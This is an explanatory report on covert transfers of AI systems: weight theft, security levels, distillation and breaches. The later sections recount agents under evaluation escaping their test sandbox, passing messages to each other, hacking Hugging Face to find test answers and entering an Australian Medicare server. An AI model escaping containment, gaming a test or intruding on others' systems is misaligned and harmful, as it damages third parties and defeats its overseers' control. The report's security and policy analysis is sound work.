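# Covert transfer of AI systems between organisations and states: law, custody and the risk of escalation

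## What a covert transfer is, and who counts as the host

A covert transfer of an AI system is a transfer from one organisation or state to another that at least one of the parties involved does not know about. The unaware party may be the one that held the system beforehand, the one whose computers receive it, or a third party whose computers carried it on the way. Covert transfers matter to governments because leading systems are expensive to build but cheap to duplicate, and because armed forces and intelligence agencies already use them. Developing one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which was written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international bodies. Duplicating one may require only access to the right files.

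### The parts of an AI system

An AI system is built around a model. Today's leading models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The strength of each connection is a number called a "weight". During training, the developer feeds the model large amounts of data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) describes the weights as essentially the knowledge of the model. Anyone who has the weights and suitable hardware can run the model without repeating the training.

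Training a model takes far more effort than copying it. Bengio and colleagues report that the first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a set of files. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive.

A model needs other software before it is of much use. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. Some of this software restrains the model, such as filters that block harmful requests or answers. Other software, which engineers call "scaffolding", extends what the model can do by giving it a memory, a browser or control of a computer. An agent is a model that has a goal and tools of this sort and takes many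 steps on its own.

The other parts are the training data, the hardware and the know-how of the people who build and operate the system. Training data is needed to rebuild a model but not to run it, though it can still be revealing. SIPRI notes that many arms producers collect and label their own data or commission a proprietary set, and their choices reflect what they want the finished model to do. The basic learning algorithms, by contrast, are mostly open source already, so a thief gains little from them.

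Weights, software and data are digital, so a person with access can copy them while the original stays in place and keeps working. Nothing goes missing that would alert the organisation that held the system. Nobody can copy a chip over a network, so whoever obtains the weights must own, buy or rent machines to run them on. Know-how in manuals and code comments is easy to copy, but experience mostly moves when people change employers.

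### Who does not know

The source host is the organisation or state that holds a system before a transfer. The receiving host is the one on whose computers or territory the system ends up, and a transit host is a third party whose computers carry or run it on the way. Covert transfers fall into three cases, depending on which of these hosts they bypass.

A system can be **taken from a source host** without the host's knowledge, as when an employee of an AI company copies the company's model weights to a server in another country. Someone on the receiving side usually knows, because they arranged the theft or paid for it. Taking data out of a network without permission is called exfiltration. The next section covers the record of such thefts and attempts.

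**A system placed with a receiving host.** A supplier delivers office software to a ministry with a foreign model hidden inside it. The ministry does not know about the model, but the source host may have planned the transfer. Both hosts may also be unaware of a transfer, if an agent copies itself onto outside computers without being told to.

In a transfer through a transit host, a thief stores stolen weights on rented servers in a second country and runs them there before sending them on to a third. The company renting out the servers does not know what the customer is running and normally has little reason to check.

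Whether a transfer is covert can depend on whether the "host" is a company or the state in which the company sits, so any claim about what the host knew has to specify which is meant. Suppose a firm sends a controlled model to a foreign partner by file transfer, without the export licence that the law requires. Both firms know what happened, but the exporting state does not. SIPRI points out that transfers of models are almost always intangible in this way, and therefore much less visible to export authorities than physical shipments. Some companies and researchers may not realise that they count as exporters.

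It also has to specify what the knowledge is about, such as the system's presence or its origin. A data centre operator may know that a large AI workload is running on its machines but not that the model came from a competitor's network.

### Moving a model, copying its abilities, acting at a distance

News reports often use "stolen AI" or "escaped AI" for events that have little in common technically. In some, the model itself moves. In others, only its abilities move, or only the effects of its actions.

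*Moving the model* means that its weights arrive on another party's computers, though the original normally stays behind. The copy may lack parts of the full system, which affects how it behaves. In a dispute between the US Department of War and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the US District Court for the Northern District of California issued an *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that describes three layers of protection on the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions; separate safeguards detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene; and users accept a policy that forbids certain uses. If someone took the weights, the trained behaviour would go with them, because it is stored in them. The real-time safeguards are separate software and would stay behind unless the thief took that too. The policy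 binds only those who agreed to it. A party with the weights can also train the model further and so change its trained behaviour over time.

*Copying the abilities* requires no access to the weights. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", so that the student learns to imitate it. This also works on closed models, which a company offers only as an online service, because the customer needs only the answers. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have produced highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples. They also note that distillation needs an existing teacher, so it spreads advanced abilities without directly advancing the frontier. The student is a different model with different weights, and it acquires only some of the teacher's abilities. When distillation is covert, the source host generally knows that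 it has a customer but is mistaken about the customer's purpose.

*Acting at a distance* means that a model runs on its own host's machines while its commands take effect on somebody else's. Using an agent to book a flight is an example, and so is an intrusion. In July 2026, agents running in an internal test environment at OpenAI executed code on the production servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the intrusion ended, and informed Hugging Face the next day. The intrusion also involved a transit host. The Stack's *OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face affected two other enterprise tech companies* reported Hugging Face's finding that the agents had used a test environment on a third company's infrastructure as their base.

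| | What crosses to the other party | What the source host can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Moving the model | The weights, with or without the surrounding software | Use its own original; it has no hold on the copy |
| Copying the abilities | Answers, which become training data for another model | Cut off access and so stop further learning; the student model remains |
| Acting at a distance | Commands, messages and code | Stop the model at home; anything it has left on the other computers remains |

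The operators of an agent that acts at a distance can stop it at a single place, if they notice what it is doing. Once weights have moved, stopping the model means finding every copy, and the holder can make another as fast as the files can be duplicated. An agent with control of a remote server could in principle install a model there, which would make the event a transfer as well as an intrusion. The law also treats the three differently. A remote command that takes effect on foreign territory raises questions of state sovereignty even when no model has been transferred.

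### Custody as five powers

Custody, in the sense that matters here, is actual control of a system, whatever the contract or the title deed may provide. It consists of five powers:

- to run the system, which means giving it inputs and using what comes out;
- to copy it;
- to change it, by further training or by altering the software around it;
- to inspect it, which covers both testing how the model behaves and seeing how people use it;
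- to switch it off.

A company that trains a model and runs it in its own data centre has all five. Once it supplies the model to someone else, the five are divided between the parties, and court papers from 2026 show in unusual detail how. Since March 2025 the Department of War has used Claude Gov, a set of Claude models for national security customers, through the platforms of partner companies. Open Magazine's *The Claude War* names the data analysis contractor Palantir and Amazon Web Services as partners from November 2024.

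The department and its contractors run the deployed model. Anthropic cannot see their prompts, and it cannot access, alter or shut down the model, as the US District Court for the Northern District of California found in August 2026. The customer's side holds most of the power to inspect the model. Before each new model goes into operation, the department and outside cloud providers test it with prompts that imitate real tasks, and compare the results with baselines and human answers. Anthropic neither performs nor supervises these tests. A monitor on Claude Gov assigns risk scores to prompts, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot intervene. The ban on using the model for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans was contractual, with no technical means of enforcement. Anthropic keeps its original weights, and whoever administers the machines that store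 the deployed weights can presumably copy them, whether or not the contract allows it.

These findings rest largely on Anthropic's own declarations. But the government did not rebut them, and by the time of the ruling it had backed away from its earlier claim that the company had a back door into deployed models.

The power to change the model is harder to assign. A deployed Claude model does not change by itself, and updating it means training a new model to replace it. Anthropic (2026) therefore argued, in a brief to the federal appeals court in Washington, that it can influence the Pentagon's use of its models only before deployment. That limit is real, but what the maker does before deployment has lasting effects. In September 2026 the appeals court, ruling on a related designation under a different statute, upheld by two votes to one the Pentagon's decision to exclude Anthropic as a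 supply chain risk. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reported that the judges noted that the company builds restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested. The majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that the company might manipulate the model's design, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

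The California court had taken a milder view of one such refusal, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the commercial model instead of Claude Gov, and Anthropic had worked with it to resolve the issue. Krumins and Ligon (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, record that Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the full appeals court on 13 October and that the case was still open in November.

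The two rulings are compatible on the technical facts. A maker can lose all control over a deployed copy even though it decided months earlier what that copy will refuse to do. How much of this a customer can discover by testing remains in dispute. In its risk memorandum of March 2026, the department described a "black box" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors, but the California court found nothing in the government's record to explain why testing before deployment would fail to reveal them.

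The same five powers help to describe a covert transfer. A thief with a complete set of weights and the machines to run them has all five over the stolen copy, and the source host has none. A developer who distils a closed model can only run the teacher, and only for as long as the source host allows it, but has full custody of the student. A receiving host with a hidden system on its servers is in the oddest position. It owns the machines and could switch the system off at any time, but it will not do so because it does not know the system is there.

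### Transfers that the host knows about

Most AI systems change hands openly. In an open release, a developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, deliberately giving up control over the copies and knowing that it cannot say where they will end up. In a licensed sale or export, the supplier and customer agree on what is being delivered, and the exporting state also knows if the law requires a licence. Anthropic's supply of models to classified US networks is an example. The company says that it worked proactively to place its models there. The networks are secret, but the government knew what it was receiving and tested the models before using them. In declared hosting abroad, a company runs its system in a foreign data centre under a contract that identifies the system. The operator knows about the system, as does the foreign government where the rules require it.

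A transfer kept secret from the public is not covert if the hosts themselves are informed. An openly released model can still be transferred covertly. If an intruder installs a freely downloadable model on a hospital's servers and runs it there without the hospital's knowledge, the hospital is a receiving host, even though nobody has taken anything from the developer.

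## How a model is taken from the organisation that holds it

An organisation can lose a model to intruders who copy the weights, to insiders who take files or know-how, or to customers who train a rival model on its answers (distillation). Security specialists have planned most thoroughly for the theft of weights, but the public record contains much more about insiders and distillation.

### RAND's security levels

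Much of the vocabulary for discussing stolen weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the US research organisation RAND (2024) that proposed five levels of security for AI companies. RAND interviewed more than 30 experts, including 14 senior employees of leading AI companies and six government specialists in information security. It used these interviews and published cases to list 38 "attack vectors", or ways to get at the weights. Attackers have already used the vast majority of them against real organisations.

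The attack vectors fall into nine categories. Four are ordinary computer attacks: running unauthorised code, compromising existing credentials, undermining the access control system, and bypassing the main defences. AI-specific attacks, which include distillation, are a fifth category. The other four are unusual access to data or networks (such as eavesdropping), physical access to the machines, attacks through suppliers, and human intelligence, which covers bribery, extortion and the planting of job candidates. The experts mostly agreed on how feasible the ordinary computer attacks are, but their answers on the physical and human ones varied widely. On AI-specific attacks, they agreed mainly that the uncertainty is large.

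RAND also ranks attackers in five "operational capacities", from hobbyists to the best-resourced state operations. Each capacity includes the abilities of those below it. The security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to these capacities, so a system's level is a claim about which attackers it can withstand. The measures RAND lists for each level are an estimate of the minimum needed to withstand them.

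| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, never on local devices; external security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Access to weights only through interfaces that make copying harder; two independent layers of security |
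| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state groups, which can mount more than 100 a year | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
| SL5 | The handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Weights on a completely isolated network, except for production use; eight independent layers |

RAND defines SL5 more cautiously than the lower levels. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" the attackers its level is meant to stop, whereas one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 not yet achievable, and expected that a company aiming for it would need help from the national security community.

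Strength against one category of attack does not make up for weakness against another. A company may guard its main copy of the weights well and still lose a less protected copy elsewhere. The experts disagreed about how much protection is enough against states. Some thought that the SL3 measures would keep out every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Some also insisted on limiting access to the weights to a number of people in the low tens, which others found unnecessary or unworkable.

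Most of this analysis assumes that a foreign state tries to take the weights in secret. The weights are much harder for a company to protect if its own country's intelligence services are prepared to act against it at home.

### Laboratories' security in 2026

A company's published list of security measures does not establish which level it has reached. RAND itself calls assessing real systems "challenging and even controversial". In a follow-up report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) write that the measures at the lower levels match good industry practice and that most leading developers might already be applying them. They write that the top two levels would change how a company operates and might require government assistance. A company could be anywhere in the wide range between these levels, and break-ins provide the most informative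 public evidence of where it stands.

In July 2026, three researchers at the cybersecurity firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees, The Indian Express reported later that year. They gained access to some internal systems, including the repository that holds most of OpenAI's code. OpenAI thanked the researchers and said it had taken steps to prevent similar attacks. It also said that the repository does not contain model weights and that much of its most sensitive work is kept in separate repositories with strict access controls.

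Systems that three outsiders can enter probably fall short of SL3. The model's weights may still meet it, because a company can protect some assets better than others. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a developer that keeps its weights at SL4 and its know-how at SL2.

In late October Cathedral Systems, a security start-up, said it had hacked into Anthropic and gained access to Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic described a smaller loss, consisting of some business contact information for customers and partners and a set of basic user account records. Neither company mentioned model weights.

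The Indian Express also reported, citing five people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI employees had been warning the company's leaders and board about lax controls since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Anybody with access to the code could see details of projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and disorder may once have deterred intruders, but AI agents can now search it. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

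OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and now reviews its internal tools regularly. The critics are mostly anonymous, and some describe conditions that the company says it has changed. But one said that in August a senior executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security infrastructure. If that is right, management had concluded that much still needed fixing.

### How long it takes to copy a model

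The size of a leading model helps the defender somewhat, because copying it over a network takes time. That time is the model's size in bits (the number of weights times the bytes per weight times eight) divided by the speed of the connection in bits per second. A model with one trillion weights at one byte each takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A connection of 1 gigabit per second can carry this in 8,000 seconds, or about 2 hours and 13 minutes, so an intruder could finish in a night.

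A limit on outgoing data can extend the time needed to copy a model from hours to months. If the machines that hold the weights can send out no more than 10 gigabytes a day, a one-terabyte copy takes 100 days, and larger models take proportionally longer. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights. Moonshot has already published them, so the model serves here only as an example of size. At one byte each, the weights would take a little over six hours to copy over a connection of one gigabit per second, and 280 days under the limit. Storing each weight in half a byte, a common way to save memory, would halve these times.

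RAND includes hardware-enforced limits of this sort among its measures for SL4. Its experts debated them heatedly. Some considered them extremely useful and expected them to interfere little with legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and very disruptive.

The sceptics have a point, because a cap does not prevent several kinds of loss. It cannot protect a second copy on a network it does not cover, or stop someone from carrying out a drive. It also does not stop small files from leaving. Ten gigabytes can hold more than 1.6 billion words of plain text, so a company's research notes and much of its source code could leave in a day. The cap must also let through answers to customers, since a commercial service exists to send them. An intruder who runs the model on the victim's own machines does not need to move the weights at all.

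Even where the cap works, it only delays the theft, and the company has to notice the intruder in the meantime. RAND points out that the most persistent attackers usually stay in a network for years before anyone discovers them, so 100 days is not very long to catch one unless somebody is watching the outgoing traffic closely.

### Insiders

Employees already have some of the access that an outside attacker must gain. RAND's experts generally agreed that employees are a significant source of risk, and SL3 is the first security level that takes them into account.

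Linwei Ding, a former Google employee, is the main example of a conviction. US authorities arrested him in March 2024 and accused him of taking thousands of pages of the company's confidential AI documents for China's benefit. A federal jury in San Francisco found him guilty in January 2026, The Indian Express reported. He took documentation, which can help a competitor build AI systems but is not itself a working model.

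A second case, at OpenAI, so far consists of allegations, and none of those reported concerns model weights. On 13 October 2026 the US Justice Department announced the arrest of a Saudi national who was then an engineer at the company. Prosecutors accuse him of hiding an audio recorder in toilet paper in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, he also used an AI tool meant for employees to search for documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and to find out which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. He was reportedly in frequent touch with a member of the Saudi royal family, who wanted him to join an AI company starting up in the kingdom. His lawyers did not respond to reporters' request for comment.

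Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term "algorithmic insights" for the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. They identify 44 attack vectors for stealing these insights, many of which don't involve hacking. Insights exist in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. Some are short enough to explain in a few sentences, so a recorder in a meeting room could pick them up, though it would be useless for copying a terabyte of weights. The 20 experts who took part in the study rated human intelligence threats as highly feasible for every type of attacker, including amateurs. They were also concerned that employees might give something away by accident at a conference or a party.

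In 2023, an outsider hacked into OpenAI and took details about its GPT-4 model. The company said the hacker had reached only Slack channels that were open to all its staff. This was probably meant to reassure, but it also shows that the details were available to everyone at the company.

### What a thief of weights still lacks

Someone who steals a complete set of weights can use the model immediately, without doing any research of their own, if they have machines to run it on and know its architecture (the arrangement of its layers and connections). RAND considers the architecture harder to protect than the weights, and notes that a thief might be able to infer it from the structure of the weights.

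Someone who steals a model's weights does not learn how the developer selected and cleaned the training data, which training methods it used, or which approaches it tried and abandoned. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe such insights as the capacity to build leading AI systems, as opposed to the use of one particular system. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains models on people's judgements of their answers. A rival that obtained the method before its publication would not have had a model to deploy, but it could have improved every language model it trained from then on.

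A stolen model also becomes outdated quickly. Between 2012 and 2023, according to research that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer with up-to-date methods could match a stolen model after two years with an eighth of the computing power used to train the original. A thief without those methods would have to steal a newer model to keep up.

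Some of the developer's innovations are visible in the weights, and a capable laboratory could study them. The developer's know-how is worth little to anyone without the chips, data and engineers to apply it, so a state with large data centres and outdated methods would gain most from it. A criminal group or a small state would have more use for the finished model, provided that it could find enough hardware to run it.

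### Distillation

A developer distils a model by sending it a large number of prompts and training another model on the answers. The developer does not need to break in or recruit anyone.

During training, the student receives a prompt and the beginning of the teacher's answer, and assigns a probability to every token, or fragment of a word, that might come next. The training algorithm then calculates a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the student gave to the token the teacher wrote. If that probability is 10%, the penalty is about 2.3, and if it is 90%, the penalty is about 0.1. The algorithm adjusts the student's weights slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats the process over the whole collection of answers. The student gradually becomes more likely to write what the teacher would have written.

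Answers that show the teacher model's reasoning are particularly useful for training a student model, because the student can learn each step as well as the result. Companies that sell access to closed models therefore have a motive to hide the full reasoning from customers.

In September 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) accused Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models on an industrial scale. Their joint advisory names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*. The agencies say that since at least late 2024 these companies have sent millions of requests to American models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, and extracted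 billions of tokens. The companies allegedly used grey-market intermediaries, known as "transfer stations", to get around regional restrictions and hide the origin of the requests, and spread the requests over pools of paid accounts to avoid usage limits. The agencies believe that the Chinese government likely knew.

CNN reported that Anthropic had accused three Chinese laboratories of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so a single account need not have stood out. The total amount of text is also small. If the answers averaged 4,000 bytes, all 16 million would come to 64 gigabytes, which could pass through a 10-gigabyte daily cap in less than a week.

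OpenAI described a more specialised campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning, which began on 1 July 2026 and grew sharply later that month. Asianet Newsable reported that, by OpenAI's account, the people behind it manipulated the models into revealing the reasoning, and did not break the company's encryption, read other users' stored conversations or compromise a database. OpenAI could not tell whether they all belonged to a single group. It attributed only a "core cluster" to individuals associated with Moonshot AI. This does not establish that Moonshot ordered the campaign or used the results.

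China rejects the accusations. A spokesperson for its Washington embassy called the American "hyping" of distillation a deliberate attack on the development of China's AI industry. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, attributed the country's progress to self-reliance and told the United States to refrain from "unfounded accusations".

Outsiders cannot easily judge how much distillation contributed to the Chinese models. The agencies call distillation "the critical core" of the companies' development work. Request logs can show how much text a customer received, but not what the customer did with it, and they do not by themselves prove that one model learned from another. The American companies hold most of the logs, compete with the firms they accuse, and have an interest in presenting their own models as hard to match.

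The dispute over DeepSeek's costs shows how difficult the accounting is. The company reported that the final training run of its V3 model cost $5.6 million, and noted that this excluded earlier research and experiments. The agencies object that the figure also ignores the true cost of the data DeepSeek obtained through distillation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute the efficiency of DeepSeek's models at least partly to better algorithms, and they count distillation from reasoning models as one of these.

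### Whether distillation is theft

Defenders of distillation can point out that it is a standard technique, as the American agencies accept. Developers use it to turn their own large models into smaller ones that are faster and cheaper to run. A customer who distils a supplier's model pays for answers and receives them, and the model's weights stay with the supplier. On this view, a customer who uses the answers to train a competing model may break the supplier's terms of use but has not stolen anything. Developers of large models also trained them on great quantities of text that other people wrote, which makes it awkward for them to complain.

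The American complaint is mainly about how the Chinese companies allegedly got the answers and how many they took. Using false accounts and disguising the origin of requests is different from buying a service openly, because a supplier that knew what the customer was doing would have refused to serve it. The complaint is stronger for hidden reasoning, which the supplier never offered for sale.

These arguments lead to different conclusions about a developer that buys answers under its own name from a supplier that allows it. The developer has done nothing wrong if the wrong lies in the deception, but if it lies in acquiring the abilities, the open purchase harms the supplier just as much as a covert one. US officials have not consistently chosen between the two arguments. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions for covert, industrial-scale distillation that would "cross the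 line into IP theft", which implies that some distillation would not. Whether a court would draw the line in the same place depends on national law.

Suppliers can make a model's output less useful for distillation. The agencies recommend checking customers' identities more carefully and, where a supplier suspects distillation, varying the answers, showing less of the reasoning or switching the customer to a weaker model without notice. A supplier may wrongly suspect an ordinary customer with heavy usage, who then pays for a worse service without knowing it. Unannounced changes could also mislead researchers who test models for safety, so the agencies advise companies to tell them when a model's behaviour has changed.

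### The Fireworks AI breaches

A model can be taken from a company that runs it for customers, as well as from its developer. In October 2026, intruders twice broke into the systems of Fireworks AI, a California company that runs open models for more than 10,000 business customers.

The AI company Fireworks discovered the first breach on 6 October. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reported that investigators blamed a well-known, financially motivated criminal group. The group had taken account and billing information from a limited number of customer accounts, along with "secrets", the digital keys that let people and programs into other systems. *Hackers Stole Thousands of Uber Drivers’ Data Through an AI Startup* (Gil) reported that the intruders also gained access to datasets and "incomplete AI models".

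The second breach of Fireworks began on 23 October, when attackers got into an outside cloud provider that hosted research and development machines for the company. The next day they used this access to run an unauthorised workload on those machines. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, relaying a Bloomberg report, put the number of exposed files in the tens of thousands.

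Only some accounts of those files mention model weights. Greig lists billing records, datasets and "other AI-related data", which could include weights. Inc. Russia, citing Fireworks, explicitly lists weights, as does *Fireworks AI meldet den zweiten Hackerangriff binnen Wochen* (Seyfferth, 2026). None of the reports identifies whose weights they were or which models they belonged to.

How serious the loss was depends on which weights were taken. Fireworks specialises in open models, whose original weights anyone can download, so a thief would gain nothing by stealing them. Losing a version that a customer had trained further on its own data would be more serious, because the changed weights might contain something that competitors could not get elsewhere. The phrase "incomplete AI models" would fit unfinished versions of this sort, though the company's description leaves other possibilities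 open.

The best-documented harm came from the theft of ordinary data and credentials. Uber lost drivers' personal information, including licence details. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, had given Fireworks a key to a storage area containing records of AI agents' coding sessions. According to Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension*, the attackers copied these records and found credentials in some of them that opened further systems at Cursor. Records of how a capable agent works through a task could also serve as training data, but there are no reports that the attackers used them that way.

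Criminals may often prefer access to a model over the model itself. Fireworks linked its breaches to "LLMjacking", in which hackers steal the credentials for a company's AI services and use or resell the access. Incident responders at Google have seen fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day. This is an easier business than stealing a model because the victim pays for the hardware and the criminals don't have to store or run the weights.

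### The public record of weight theft

As of December 2025, nobody had publicly confirmed the theft of weights from a frontier model, meaning one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. But RAND had counted one case by 2024, and arguably a second, in which such a model's weights leaked and could not be recalled. It cited a language model from Meta in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed the leak in January 2024. These models became available to the public, whereas a spy would normally want to keep a stolen copy secret.

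The intrusions of 2026 have not clearly changed this record. The reports on OpenAI and Anthropic describe access to code, internal messages and account data. According to accounts that quote its notice, Fireworks lost control of some model weights, but nobody has identified a closed frontier model among them. Google's threat analysts reported in September that hackers were increasingly targeting AI companies' proprietary models and source code.

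The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that no theft has happened. A victim may not notice the copying, or may prefer to keep quiet about it. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Organisations with far more experience of espionage than any AI company have also lost closely guarded material. US intelligence agencies, for example, have lost their own hacking tools to outsiders.

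## How an AI system enters a host's computers without its knowledge

In the best-documented intrusions by AI agents in 2026, the agents sent commands to the host's computers while the model stayed with its developer. In the largest case, the agents also sent programs they had written. A complete model can also enter the host's computers, for example inside a product whose seller does not disclose which model it is built on.

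### The Hugging Face intrusion

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking an internal OpenAI test, ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. A research model that OpenAI had no plans to release drove most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and the test environment was not supposed to give them internet access. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2026) quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that the entire intrusion was an attempt to cheat on the test. The agents were looking for the test's solutions, which they had inferred might be stored on Hugging Face.

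In May, agents in OpenAI's training runs began leaving messages for each other on an internal server that supplied their software packages, and by 26 May some had used the server to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this at about the same time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July the volume of agent activity caused the server to fail. OpenAI rebuilt it with tighter settings and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet within about a day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warning signs that the company missed and failed to act on.

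On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and shared them with the other agents. The next morning (in UTC, as given in OpenAI's technical report), an agent uploaded a file that caused a Hugging Face production server to disclose internal credentials. An agent first ran a command on a production server at 16:07 that day. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code in one place to having administrator-level access across several clusters of machines.

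By 13 July they had executed code on 41 of the workers that process datasets, downloaded four private code repositories and copied private data, including a 731-megabyte file from another security benchmark. They had also obtained credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts and internal messaging platform. Hugging Face later recovered records of about 17,600 actions.

The agents sent commands and files into Hugging Face's systems, along with a small control program that ran on the compromised servers, fetched instructions and returned the results. OpenAI ran the evaluation on its own infrastructure, and the evidence that the two companies have published indicates that the models' weights never left it. OpenAI could therefore end the activity from its own systems, although it took some time to find everything running there. It reported by 23 July that it had shut down all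 work involving the research model's family and locked down the weights, but it then found another version still running and shut that down on 29 July.

The transit host in this intrusion was Modal, a cloud computing service, where the agents used a customer's application as their base. They took control of the customer's container, an isolated compartment for running software, but Modal says its platform was not compromised. OpenAI (2026) reported that the agents had used credentials exposed on the internet to enter four accounts, each on a different outside service. They used one account as a relay and staging point, stored data in another, and only read from the other two.

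Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself, from a combination of security signals that its monitoring system had sorted using language models. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that the attacker had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and that the company had found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets. The company knew that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, but not which model powered it.

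On 17 July OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. It did not yet know that its own agents were responsible. The alert that led to the discovery came on 19 July and concerned agents' activity inside OpenAI's network, not Hugging Face. While investigating the alert the next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the intrusion. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

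Two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis in August. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The account of the earlier warnings therefore depends mainly on OpenAI, which had outside advisers check its key findings. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents had been active on the message board for days, but OpenAI expanded that monitoring after it knew what to look for.

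### The Medicare portal

Three weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion, an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government server without OpenAI or the government noticing. The server ran a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) describes the breach as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

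OpenAI had given the agent a question about public spending on medicine as part of an internal evaluation. Almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages, which the government tabled in parliament in November, show what happened next. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. At about four or five in the morning on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to the Medicare portal. (It was still 18 June in the United States, which is the date most reports give.)

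The agent found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It read parts of the internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created and read back a small test file. The portal is an old, standalone system that researchers use for aggregate figures, and does not hold patients' records. OpenAI said the information accessed included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that it had found no evidence of lasting access.

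The instructions and the test file crossed the boundary. The agent was an internal OpenAI system under evaluation, and there is no indication that its weights were transferred. A foreign company's agent nevertheless executed instructions on one of the government's servers, and the government learned of this only from the company.

The documents show that OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of earlier training and test runs begun after the Hugging Face incident. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) dates the discovery to 11 August. OpenAI sent its first notice on 10 September, 84 days after the breach and about a month after finding it. It attributed the delay between discovery and notice to "validating and investigating the facts", quoted in ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

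The notice was an email to a mailbox where the public can report security flaws. It arrived at 2.42 a.m., and staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, opened it during a routine check almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard about the incident nine days after the email arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it on 24 September, Australian time.

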